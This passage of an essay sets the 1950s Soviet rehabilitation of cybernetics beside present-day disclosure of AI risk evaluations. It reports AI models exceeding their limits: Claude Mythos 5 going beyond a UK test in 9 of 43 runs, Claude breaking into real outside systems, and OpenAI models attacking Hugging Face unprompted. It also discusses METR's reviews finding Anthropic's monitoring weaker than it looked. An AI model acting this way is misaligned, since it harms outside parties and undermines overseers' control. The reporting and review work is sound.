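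Government testers provide a second source. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Its report therefore exposed a weakness in its own methods as well as in Anthropic's model. Anthropic published its analysis in October, alongside another report from the institute.

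Outside evaluators can sometimes compare several companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR's president also took its findings to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, where he described the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and similar risks across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His testimony is public, unlike the plea to the Central Committee that Panov had to classify.

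### METR's review of October 2026

METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator can learn, and how much of that can reach the public. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm. It thought severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thought monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered.

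Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the overall rating as their best guess. They believed the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

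The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will last. If a model is safe because it cannot carry out a complicated plan without being caught, a more capable successor may not be safe. Protection that comes from monitors reliably catching bad behaviour may last as models become more capable, provided the monitors improve too. A reader who knew only that METR and Anthropic both rated the risk "low" would not know that they disagreed about the reason.

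The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could not inspect the company's systems as its employees could. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

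Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the publication of such a critical review. This is weaker evidence about the arrangement itself, because the public might never have learned of a review that the company had blocked.

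METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This was a small mistake, but the survey was also small, and Anthropic's own reviewers had missed it.

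Gyges (2026) answers the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat "No". He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

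Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can publish a warning but cannot stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. His argument about independence is harder to test, because METR might habitually accept Anthropic's ratings out of friendship or because they are correct. In the October review, at least, METR gave reasons that a friendly reviewer would have had a motive to leave out. Its work has also prompted discoveries by others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. While collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar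 severity.

### More access, more redaction

On 15 October, five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced closer cooperation with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR access like an employee's and confirmed that METR would publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment and office space. The editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analyses. However, Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

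A larger METR study, published three weeks later, shows how much that power can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But readers could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

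METR saw much less for its October review than for its November study, but Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. In the November study, METR could publish a smaller share of the evidence that mattered. This is a predictable drawback of closer access, because the most revealing evidence about a company's research is often what its competitors would most like to have.

The private and public versions of the August report differed on this subject too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor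 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but concealed how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Lavrent'ev's two statements about the ten-year gap differed much more sharply, but in both cases the fuller account of an uncomfortable number stayed internal.

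Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on new models, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. As with the Ministry, secrecy helps the organisation that asks for it. But Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason, while the Ministry talked about spies when it was probably also thinking of the Academy. If Anthropic's methods would help others speed up, publishing them could also increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

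Secrecy can also hold back safety work, by leaving researchers in much the same position as the Soviet engineer who knew more about foreign computers than about the one across town. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it very hard to share details privately. Researchers at one company study another's system cards to learn how it trains or monitors its models, but usually find too little detail to copy the method.

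Cotra gives two further reasons for openness. Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from fast progress and might strike a different balance between safety and speed, but they cannot contribute much without the evidence. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If METR announced only that a risk was low, nobody could tell whether it had investigated well or been too friendly to the companies. She accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the instructions METR gave the AI models that helped with the analysis.

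### What employees may disclose

Employees can reveal what a company and its evaluators choose not to publish, but they risk their jobs and sometimes their savings. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI released former employees from these promises and said it would not take anyone's shares.

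The next month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a right to warn. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public where no such process existed.

California adopted part of this idea in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not punish certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act, or that a "catastrophic risk" poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,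 or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell each person who uses it, every month, what they have done about the report.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with suitable authority inside the company. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and published his warning, so the act would probably not have protected him if he had stayed at Anthropic. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees and would have to rely on their contract. Other Californian laws protect workers more generally when they report illegal conduct, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

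These limits are defensible because an employee on another team may misunderstand a test result, and a public post can spread a dangerous detail before anyone checks it. The attorney general can investigate in private. But an official who receives a report may lack the expertise to judge it, or may decide for political reasons to do nothing. The act then gives the employee no protected way to take the concern further. Still, a Soviet engineer who told a newspaper about the BESM would have risked much more. A decree of June 1947 threatened officials who disclosed state secrets with eight to twelve years in a labour camp.

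SB 53 also created a secret channel. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the largest developers must send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so officials can learn facts that the public cannot, as with Lebedev and Keldysh's report. But starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with identifying details removed.

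### When secrecy is justified

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that some findings would help an attacker. If an evaluator discovers that a company's monitors miss a certain kind of request, criminals could use a full description to evade the monitors. The same is true of a test showing exactly how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Soviet officials also had good reason to worry about spies, because they employed many themselves. A former intelligence officer at the Soviet consulate in New York claimed to have obtained more than 20,000 pages of classified American documents between 1942 and 1946, some of them about computers.

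A company that shares its most sensitive records with outside evaluators depends on their security as well as its own. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and had systematically probed its systems in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

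Panov's argument suggests a useful test for such cases, which is whether publication would give an adversary new information. Foreign experts already assumed that the Soviet Union had electronic computers, so admitting it would have done almost no harm. A detailed description of an unrepaired weakness in a monitoring system would give an attacker new information. It is harder to decide whether to publish the fact that the monitoring is weaker than it looks. Publishing it might encourage an attacker, but would also help customers and lawmakers judge how much to rely on the company's assurances. METR was able to publish this fact without giving the examples.

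Commercial secrets require a different judgement, because a company cannot impartially decide how much the public needs to know about what it wants to keep secret. The Party made the mistake of leaving such a decision to an interested body when it let the Ministry rule on the Academy's announcements. SB 53 partly avoids this mistake for the safety documents that companies must publish. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

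## How the verdict was reversed

Anatolii Kitov, the first Soviet defender of cybernetics, discovered it through a copy of Wiener's book in the secret library of the Ministry's design bureau, where engineers were building the STRELA. Ordinary research libraries had withdrawn the book. Kitov, the officer who later reported to Aksel' Berg on Western computing, had graduated from the artillery academy with a gold medal in 1950, and the army had sent him to the bureau to look for military uses of computers. He decided that cybernetics was the opposite of a pseudoscience. Peters dates the discovery to 1952, while a biography reprinted in Flores's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) dates it to 1951.

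Kitov took the idea to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who encouraged him to write an article and promised to co-author it. Kitov wrote the draft in the secret library. Lyapunov then suggested a third author, Sergei Sobolev, the deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, who had helped Bruk's team get vacuum tubes. They visited Sobolev at his country house west of Moscow, where he discussed the draft with them and agreed to add his name. Nobody knows how much of the text he wrote, but his name was valuable because critics would have found it hard to accuse someone who had helped build the Soviet atomic bomb of serving imperialism.

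In 1952 Kitov and Lyapunov offered the article to *Voprosy filosofii*. The editors agreed to publish it if the Communist Party gave permission. Peters suggests that the editors may have expected the Party to refuse, which would have spared them from rejecting the article themselves, or may have wanted a real debate. The Party's science officials listened to the two men, asked some questions, and replied that the attitude to cybernetics had to change but could not change all at once. They advised the men to give several public lectures first. The officials apparently raised no objection to the science, but this account comes from an interview Kitov gave more than forty years later.

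Stalin died in March 1953, and the lectures began around the middle of that year. The authors spoke to engineers, mathematicians and biologists, and at the Academy's computer institute. The lectures prepared the public, as the officials had wanted, and served as a kind of peer review. The authors used listeners' comments in the final text and thanked eight people by name.

Korolyuk's *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics* describes one of these events, a meeting of the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954, which he attended as a postgraduate student. Kitov spoke first, in uniform, to a packed hall, and Korolyuk asks who would have dared to contradict him. Lyapunov followed with a talk on the connection between computers and mathematical logic. Korolyuk believed that Kitov's speech alone had settled the matter. He was writing in 2008 as an admirer, and he was too optimistic, since the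 *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* condemned cybernetics in 1954. But his memory of the uniform suggests that Kitov's position, as well as his arguments, impressed the audience.

### What the three mathematicians argued

"The Main Features of Cybernetics" appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in August 1955. Most of its thirteen pages were technical. Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev divided the field into the theories of information, electronic computers and automatic control. They compared information to energy, a concept that had allowed physicists to study very different processes in the same terms.

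They explained control as the use of a small amount of energy to direct a large amount. A telephone call uses the same small current whether the caller wants to stop a factory, summon the fire brigade or congratulate a friend, and its effect depends on the message. In an automatic system, a controller sends such signals to a machine, receives signals about what the machine is actually doing, and corrects its instructions.

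The three mathematicians answered the charge of mechanicism by accepting that a nerve cell behaves much like a two-position switch but listing differences between brains and computers. A brain keeps working when some of its cells die, whereas one bad contact could stop a computer of the 1950s. They also conceded that people think with words, which Pavlov had stressed and "Materialist" had used as an argument against cybernetics in the same journal, but they denied that this counted against the field. They wrote that a computer would no more replace the brain than an excavator replaces hands. It could still give physiologists simple models of nervous processes to experiment on, where previously they could only observe.

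These scientific arguments answered the best of the earlier criticism. The political arguments came mainly at the end, where the authors corrected what the Soviet press had said about Wiener. They wrote that he had not wanted machines to replace workers, but had warned that automation would harm people in a society where everything was for sale. They added that he had been very cautious about applying mathematics to social questions. They praised his "sharp criticism of capitalist society" and regretted that he did not recognise the need for a social revolution.

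This portrait was largely accurate, and much closer to Wiener's book than Iaroshevskii's "semanticists-cannibals" had been, but it was selective. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), Gerovitch points out that Wiener's second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, criticised the control of communication in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Wiener's Soviet defenders left out his comparison of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who hunted for communists in American institutions, with Stalin's police chief, Lavrentii Beria.

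The authors then turned the fear of foreign influence against their opponents. They wrote that reactionaries abroad might have deliberately spread an idealistic interpretation of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists and hold back an important field. This would mean that the philosophers who thought they were resisting an American plot had been deceived by one. The authors offered no evidence, and Peters doubts that they believed it. But Soviet officials already suspected that Western publications contained false leads, so the idea would have sounded plausible. It also gave the authors a reply to the charge of "kowtowing" before anyone could make it.

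The article closed with a call to expose the "hostile ideology" of capitalists who frightened workers with talk of robots. It added that automation would make work easier and more productive in a socialist society.

### The prosecutor for the defence

The second article, by Ernest Kolman, followed immediately in the same issue. Kolman was a philosopher and failed mathematician who had spent decades attacking other scholars for ideological errors, and his victims sometimes called him the "dark angel". He had helped ruin the founders of the Moscow school of mathematics, some of whom had connected the theory of infinite sets with religious mysticism. He had also defended Lysenko.

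This record made him useful. A philosopher could have told the three mathematicians to stick to mathematics, but not Kolman, who quoted Marx, Engels and Lenin as fluently as any critic. Kolman also knew how such attacks worked and could answer the likely ones in advance. His support was more informative than a mathematician's, because when someone who usually condemns new theories defends one, he has probably found something in it or sensed that the official line is about to change.

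Kolman did not always follow the party line. After the war he spent time in a labour camp because his interpretation of Marxism departed from it. He therefore took some risk by lecturing in favour of cybernetics at Moscow State University in 1954, before the journal had published any defence of it.

*Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman, 1956), a Czech version of the article, makes a better scientific case than Kolman's reputation would suggest. Kolman defended the use of analogy by citing James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the behaviour of electric and magnetic fields by comparing them to an incompressible fluid. The comparison worked because the fields and the fluid followed the same equations, even though Maxwell did not think electricity was a fluid.

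Kolman applied the same reasoning to a toy that an English firm hired out to schools. An iron mouse searched a box of 25 cells for a piece of iron bacon. It wandered for 120 seconds on its first attempt, then took the shortest path on its second and arrived in 15. The firm advertised this as a demonstration of the conditioned reflex. Kolman thought it absurd to say that the machine had formed a reflex, but reasonable to say that lasting electrical connections had formed in it that prevented unnecessary movements. In his view, an animal and a machine could resemble each other in this limited way without being the same kind of thing.

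Kolman also gave cybernetics, an American science, a Russian history. He named as its forerunners several Soviet engineers, as well as the St Petersburg engineer Odhner, who had improved the calculating machine, and the mathematician Aleksei Krylov, who had built a machine for solving differential equations. Peters says that this history borders on the outlandish, and notes that Kolman did not mention Odhner's Swedish origins. Most of the contributions were real, however. Shannon's theory, for example, used the elder Andrei Markov's work on chains of events in which each depends on the one before. Kolman invented the idea that these people belonged to a single tradition that led to cybernetics.

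Kolman's list of forerunners of cybernetics left out a better one, Aleksandr Bogdanov, whom Peters mentions. Bogdanov was an early Bolshevik who in 1913 proposed a universal science of organisation that was rather like cybernetics without the mathematics. Kolman may have omitted him on purpose, because the list was meant to protect cybernetics and Lenin had attacked Bogdanov's philosophy in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, a book that Kolman quotes in his article.

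Kolman praised Wiener for criticising American monopolies, and claimed that American libraries had withdrawn Wiener's second book because of this criticism. But he then wrote that Soviet readers should not judge cybernetics by Wiener's political views, and that Wiener's philosophy was not decisive either. Most of what Agapov and Iaroshevskii wrote in 1950 and 1951 would have broken this rule. Kolman also broke it himself when he went on to claim that capitalists used cybernetics to frighten educated employees with unemployment, and that the situation in the Soviet Union was exactly the opposite.

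The defenders used both scientific and political arguments. Some, such as the comparison of nerve cells with switches or the defence of analogy, would have interested a reader who cared nothing for communism. Others depended on origin and loyalty, as the attacks had done. Wiener became acceptable because he disliked capitalism, and automation because socialists would use it. None of the defenders disputed the Party's right to judge a science by whom it served. They argued that the critics had judged cybernetics wrongly by that standard.

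### Would an enemy pay for nonsense?

Kolman's most effective argument was about American spending on cybernetics. In his 1954 lecture he said it would be a mistake to think that "our enemies are busy with nonsensical things". He repeated the point in the article, writing that the West had built institutes for cybernetics, held congresses and published special journals. It would hardly have gone to such expense merely to discredit Pavlov, he argued, when ordinary propaganda was much cheaper.

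This argument was clever because it used the critics' own assumption that the Americans were dangerous and calculating. It also offered some evidence of the theory's value, since people who spend their own money on an idea have a reason to check whether it works. That evidence is weaker the more often they waste money.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Soviet official thought cybernetics was as likely to be useful as useless. Suppose Americans would fund such a field 80% of the time if it was useful, and 40% of the time if it was useless but fashionable. Learning that they had funded it should raise his estimate that it was useful from 50% to about 67%. If Americans funded useless but fashionable fields 70% of the time, the same news should raise it only to about 53%. Kolman did not discuss how often capitalists funded useless fields.

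He also conflated military spending on computers with spending on cybernetic theory. The American armed forces spent a great deal on computers and automatic weapons, as "Materialist" had documented. That showed that computers were valuable, which nobody in the Soviet government doubted, but it was much weaker evidence for the theory that linked machines with brains and societies. The Macy Foundation sponsored the best-known American meetings on cybernetics, ten gatherings of scholars from many fields between 1946 and 1953, which cost far less than a missile programme.

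Kolman's argument has a further weakness when combined with his colleagues' theory of deliberate deception. Kolman took serious Western work on cybernetics as a sign that the field was valuable, while his colleagues thought foolish Western writing about it might be a sign of the same thing. The two claims are compatible, but together they mean that almost nothing an American published could have counted against cybernetics.

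### Why the change came when it did

The order of events rules out some simple explanations.

| Date | In favour of cybernetics | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 | *Voprosy filosofii* agrees to publish a defence if the Party allows it | *Literaturnaya gazeta* calls cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists |
| 1953 | After Stalin's death in March, Kitov and Lyapunov begin their lectures | After Stalin's death, *Voprosy filosofii* publishes "Materialist" |
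| 1954 | Kitov addresses the Moscow Mathematical Society; Kolman lectures at the university | The *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* condemns cybernetics |
| 1955 | *Voprosy filosofii* publishes both defences | Hostile articles continue |

The effort to defend cybernetics began before Stalin's death, since Kitov and Lyapunov had already taken their article to the journal. Two of the best-known attacks came after he died. The two articles defending cybernetics had been in print for half a year by February 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech to a Party congress and opened the most famous period of reform. At the same congress he also called for much more automation in industry.

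The published accounts do not give the date of the meeting between the authors and the Party's science officials, though the date matters. If it took place in 1952, officials were willing to change the line while Stalin was alive. If it took place after his death in March 1953, that may be the only reason they felt free to say so. Even a firm date would not show what would have happened if he had lived another five years.

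Krushanov uses the same chronology to argue that there was no planned campaign in 1953. He writes that the leaders were fighting over Stalin's succession and nobody was in a position to order an attack on cybernetics. He thinks it very likely that *Voprosy filosofii* published "Materialist" because its new chief editor, Fedor Konstantinov, needed to mark his arrival with a striking ideological action. This would explain how the journal could agree to publish a defence and then print an attack. Krushanov has no document showing Konstantinov's motive, though, and officials used to attacking Western science hardly needed a new order to continue.

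Military demand predated the first press attack, so it poorly explains the timing of the reversal. The condemnation also didn't stop the armed forces from getting what they wanted. According to the Nautilus essay, computer specialists paid lip service to the campaign in their political education sessions, then went back to designing military control systems on cybernetic principles. The army received seven STRELA computers even though no one had withdrawn the criticism.

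The military mattered more because it protected people who defended cybernetics. Kitov could read Wiener's forbidden book because he worked in a secret bureau, and he could defend it as a military officer. Sobolev had prestige from his work on the atomic bomb, and Berg was a deputy minister. These men could speak with less fear than most scholars, and they knew that the critics had misrepresented Wiener.

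Not every computer specialist was on their side. Ekaterina Shkabara and Lebedev, who had helped build the country's first electronic computer, had both criticised Wiener's ideas. Krushanov repeats a story, which another historian heard from an anonymous source, that Shkabara then wrote the 1954 dictionary entry, one of the most insulting Soviet descriptions of cybernetics, and persuaded Lebedev to approve it. The story has no better support than that, though their earlier criticism is consistent with it.

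Evidence of Western progress also accumulated gradually. In 1950 Lavrent'ev had told his staff about a ten-year lag behind the West, and an official who knew this in 1954 would have had more reason to worry than before. Kolman's argument gave such an official a patriotic reason to tolerate an American theory. But the lag had been just as embarrassing when *Literaturnaya gazeta* was calling Wiener's followers obscurantists.

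Other sciences show that Stalin's death was neither necessary for a science to escape condemnation nor enough to free one. The bomb project had protected relativity and quantum mechanics while he was alive, and geneticists remained under Lysenko's power for more than a decade after he died. The most likely explanation is that his death made officials less afraid of changing the official line, and that cybernetics benefited early because people with military standing had already prepared its defence. Three sciences are limited evidence, however, because they differed in many other ways. For example, Lysenko had Khrushchev's personal support, while cybernetics had no opponent of comparable power.

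### The same argument in Washington

Within a few years American officials were worrying about Soviet cybernetics for much the same reason Kolman had worried about American cybernetics. In 1961 the Communist Party put the field in its programme, and a volume by the Academy's new cybernetics council promised great benefits for the economy. An American reviewer quoted by Baltic Worlds suggested that cybernetics might be part of how Khrushchev meant to carry out his earlier threat to "bury" the West. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics.

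John Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, presented it to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and others on 15 October 1962 at the house of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Ford was describing a Soviet strategy for building communism by cybernetics, but the talk stopped when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

The officials remained interested in cybernetics despite the missile crisis. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He argued that communist countries had a common programme to win the Cold War by cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. On 20 October Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries controlled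 by computers that taught themselves. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

Ford and Kolman can't both have been right about the United States. In 1954 Kolman described a huge Western effort in cybernetics, but eight years later Ford saw no American programme at all. Each man was trying to persuade his own government, and describing a determined rival helped his case. Western interest had also helped Soviet mathematicians defend cybernetics, and the Soviet enthusiasm that followed alarmed the CIA.

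In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel of experts to compare the two countries. Its members included the mathematician John Tukey and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had already written on 1 November that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American corporations were doing separately. The Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. Herbert Simon, like Arrow a future Nobel laureate, also took part in the panel's work and later called the CIA's report "a fairy story".

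The CIA did not accept this. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. It reported that Soviet architects were already drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of a national economic information system. But the institute meant to develop the system had no building of its own. It received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. In 1966 the CIA counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become part of a network, but most had a single machine and were not connected to anything. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of the "cybernetics binge", the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

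The analysts' sources help to explain the mistake. A CIA report of 1964 on Soviet research into artificial intelligence relied chiefly on published Soviet literature. It made the careful, conditional judgement that such research would greatly help a centralised state if it improved decisions about the economy. But Soviet enthusiasts wrote much of that literature to win support at home, and they had good reason to make plans sound like achievements. Other American researchers made more modest claims based on the same enthusiasm. *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964) introduced the field to government officials and the armed forces because it had become a subject of intense interest in the USSR, which was true and did not depend on a plan for world conquest.

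Simon joked that the panel had been too honest. If its members had confirmed the danger, he wrote, American research in artificial intelligence would have had all the money it could use for years. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency did begin to fund the field generously in 1963. Marvin Minsky of MIT said of that period, "It was heaven". The alarm may have contributed, but J. C. R. Licklider, the agency's director of computing research, had been interested in cybernetics and computers for years, and we cannot tell from the timing what he would have done without Ford.

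The word "cybernetics" did not benefit in the same way. Baltic Worlds quotes Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cyberneticist, who remembered officials trying to "chase out" the field. Wiener's pacifism had already made it suspect, and Soviet support made it more so. Researchers kept using ideas about feedback and communication between people and computers, usually without the name. The United States thus ended up much like the Soviet Union in 1953, with a government that paid for computers but was wary of the term "cybernetics".

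### Racing China and talking to it

People now use competition with China to argue both for and against AI safety work. The best-known example is the Trump administration's argument that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. But the administration has also used the rivalry to justify safety testing, as when CAISI measured how easily attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models. These experiments would have been useful whatever country the models came from, but the rivalry gave officials a reason to fund them.

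Sometimes the same official makes both arguments. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, The News International's *Trump’s Beijing summit 2026* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed discussions on AI guardrails. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was of the "utmost importance" and that innovation had to come with as much safety as possible.

The argument for speed is serious. A country that pauses while its rival continues may lose military and economic power, and the rival that takes the lead may be less careful. Governments also can't easily see what their rivals' laboratories are doing. Safety advocates reply that a system nobody can control would endanger the country that built it as well. A lead is then worth less than it seems, and a race gives both countries a reason to skip the tests that might show the system can't be controlled.

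Much depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. If both most want to race ahead while the other pauses, and least want to pause while the other races, each will race whatever it expects the other to do, and a promise to slow down does little unless someone can check it. If both instead believe that racing could end in a disaster for everyone, each would prefer to be careful as long as the other is, so talks can help simply by letting each side show that it shares the fear. We can't tell from Chinese spending on AI which description is right, because it shows that Chinese leaders expect AI to be valuable, and a valuable technology can also be dangerous.

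The CIA's experience showed that estimates of a rival's strength also need checking. A Chinese plan or a boastful article is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do. Tests of the models themselves are better evidence, and so are counts of working machines, which would have quickly corrected the CIA's picture of Soviet computing.

The US government has not treated its lead as more important than everything else. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased some export controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while strictly controlling the most advanced ones. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They may be right, but a government that will accept some risk to its lead for trade could also accept some for safety.

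The talks on AI began vaguely. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) quotes Trump as saying after the May summit that he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together" on guardrails. When a reporter asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue between the two countries without setting a date, and that the American government at first announced nothing similar. One contributor to DigiChina's forum nevertheless counted the first steps towards joint institutions among the summit's most important results.

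The American announcement came in September, the same month Trump called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. After another summit, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements.

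The talks don't prove that Trump privately believes in the danger he mocks in public. A president can think that an AI takeover is a fantasy and still worry about terrorists, hackers or a computer that misreads a radar screen. The promise of human control over AI is in the Chinese account, and Trump's own words committed him to very little. Chinese interest in the subject makes it harder to maintain that American activists invented it, but this is Kolman's argument again, with the same limits. Chinese leaders may be afraid of losing control of AI, or they may hope that talks will slow the Americans down or help China buy chips.

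The incident channel could be useful whatever either president believes. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without orders from anyone at the company. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack by the United States. American officials would have to tell them quickly it was an accident and give them enough evidence to believe it.

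## What official favour did to the field

The two articles of 1955 made cybernetics respectable, and the Party officially endorsed it six years later. In 1959 the Academy set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel' Berg, the admiral who had asked Kitov to report on Western computing. The council published the first volume of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just before the Twenty-Second Party Congress. At the congress, according to Peters, the Central Committee promoted cybernetics as "one of the major tools of the creation of a communist society". Khrushchev told the delegates to apply it in production, research, planning, accounting and management, and the new Party programme promised much the same.

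Soviet journalists, who had mocked "thinking machines" in 1950, now called computers "machines of communism". Baltic Worlds quotes Berg's 1962 prediction that computers would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". That June, about 1,000 specialists, including mathematicians, economists, linguists and physicians, met in Moscow to discuss the philosophical problems of cybernetics. They defined it as the science that "deals with the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems", a definition broad enough that it could cover both guided missiles and government ministries.

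### A science of everything

The leading cyberneticists could not agree on a narrower definition. Andrei Kolmogorov, perhaps the country's greatest mathematician, based the field on information. Andrei Markov the younger preferred to base it on networks of causes and probabilities, Lyapunov on set theory, and Sergei Iablonskii on algebraic logic. In 1958 Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev listed four definitions in a single article: the study of control systems; Wiener's study of control in machines, living things and societies; Kolmogorov's study of how systems transmit, process and store information; and Lyapunov's study of the structure of algorithms, or step-by-step procedures.

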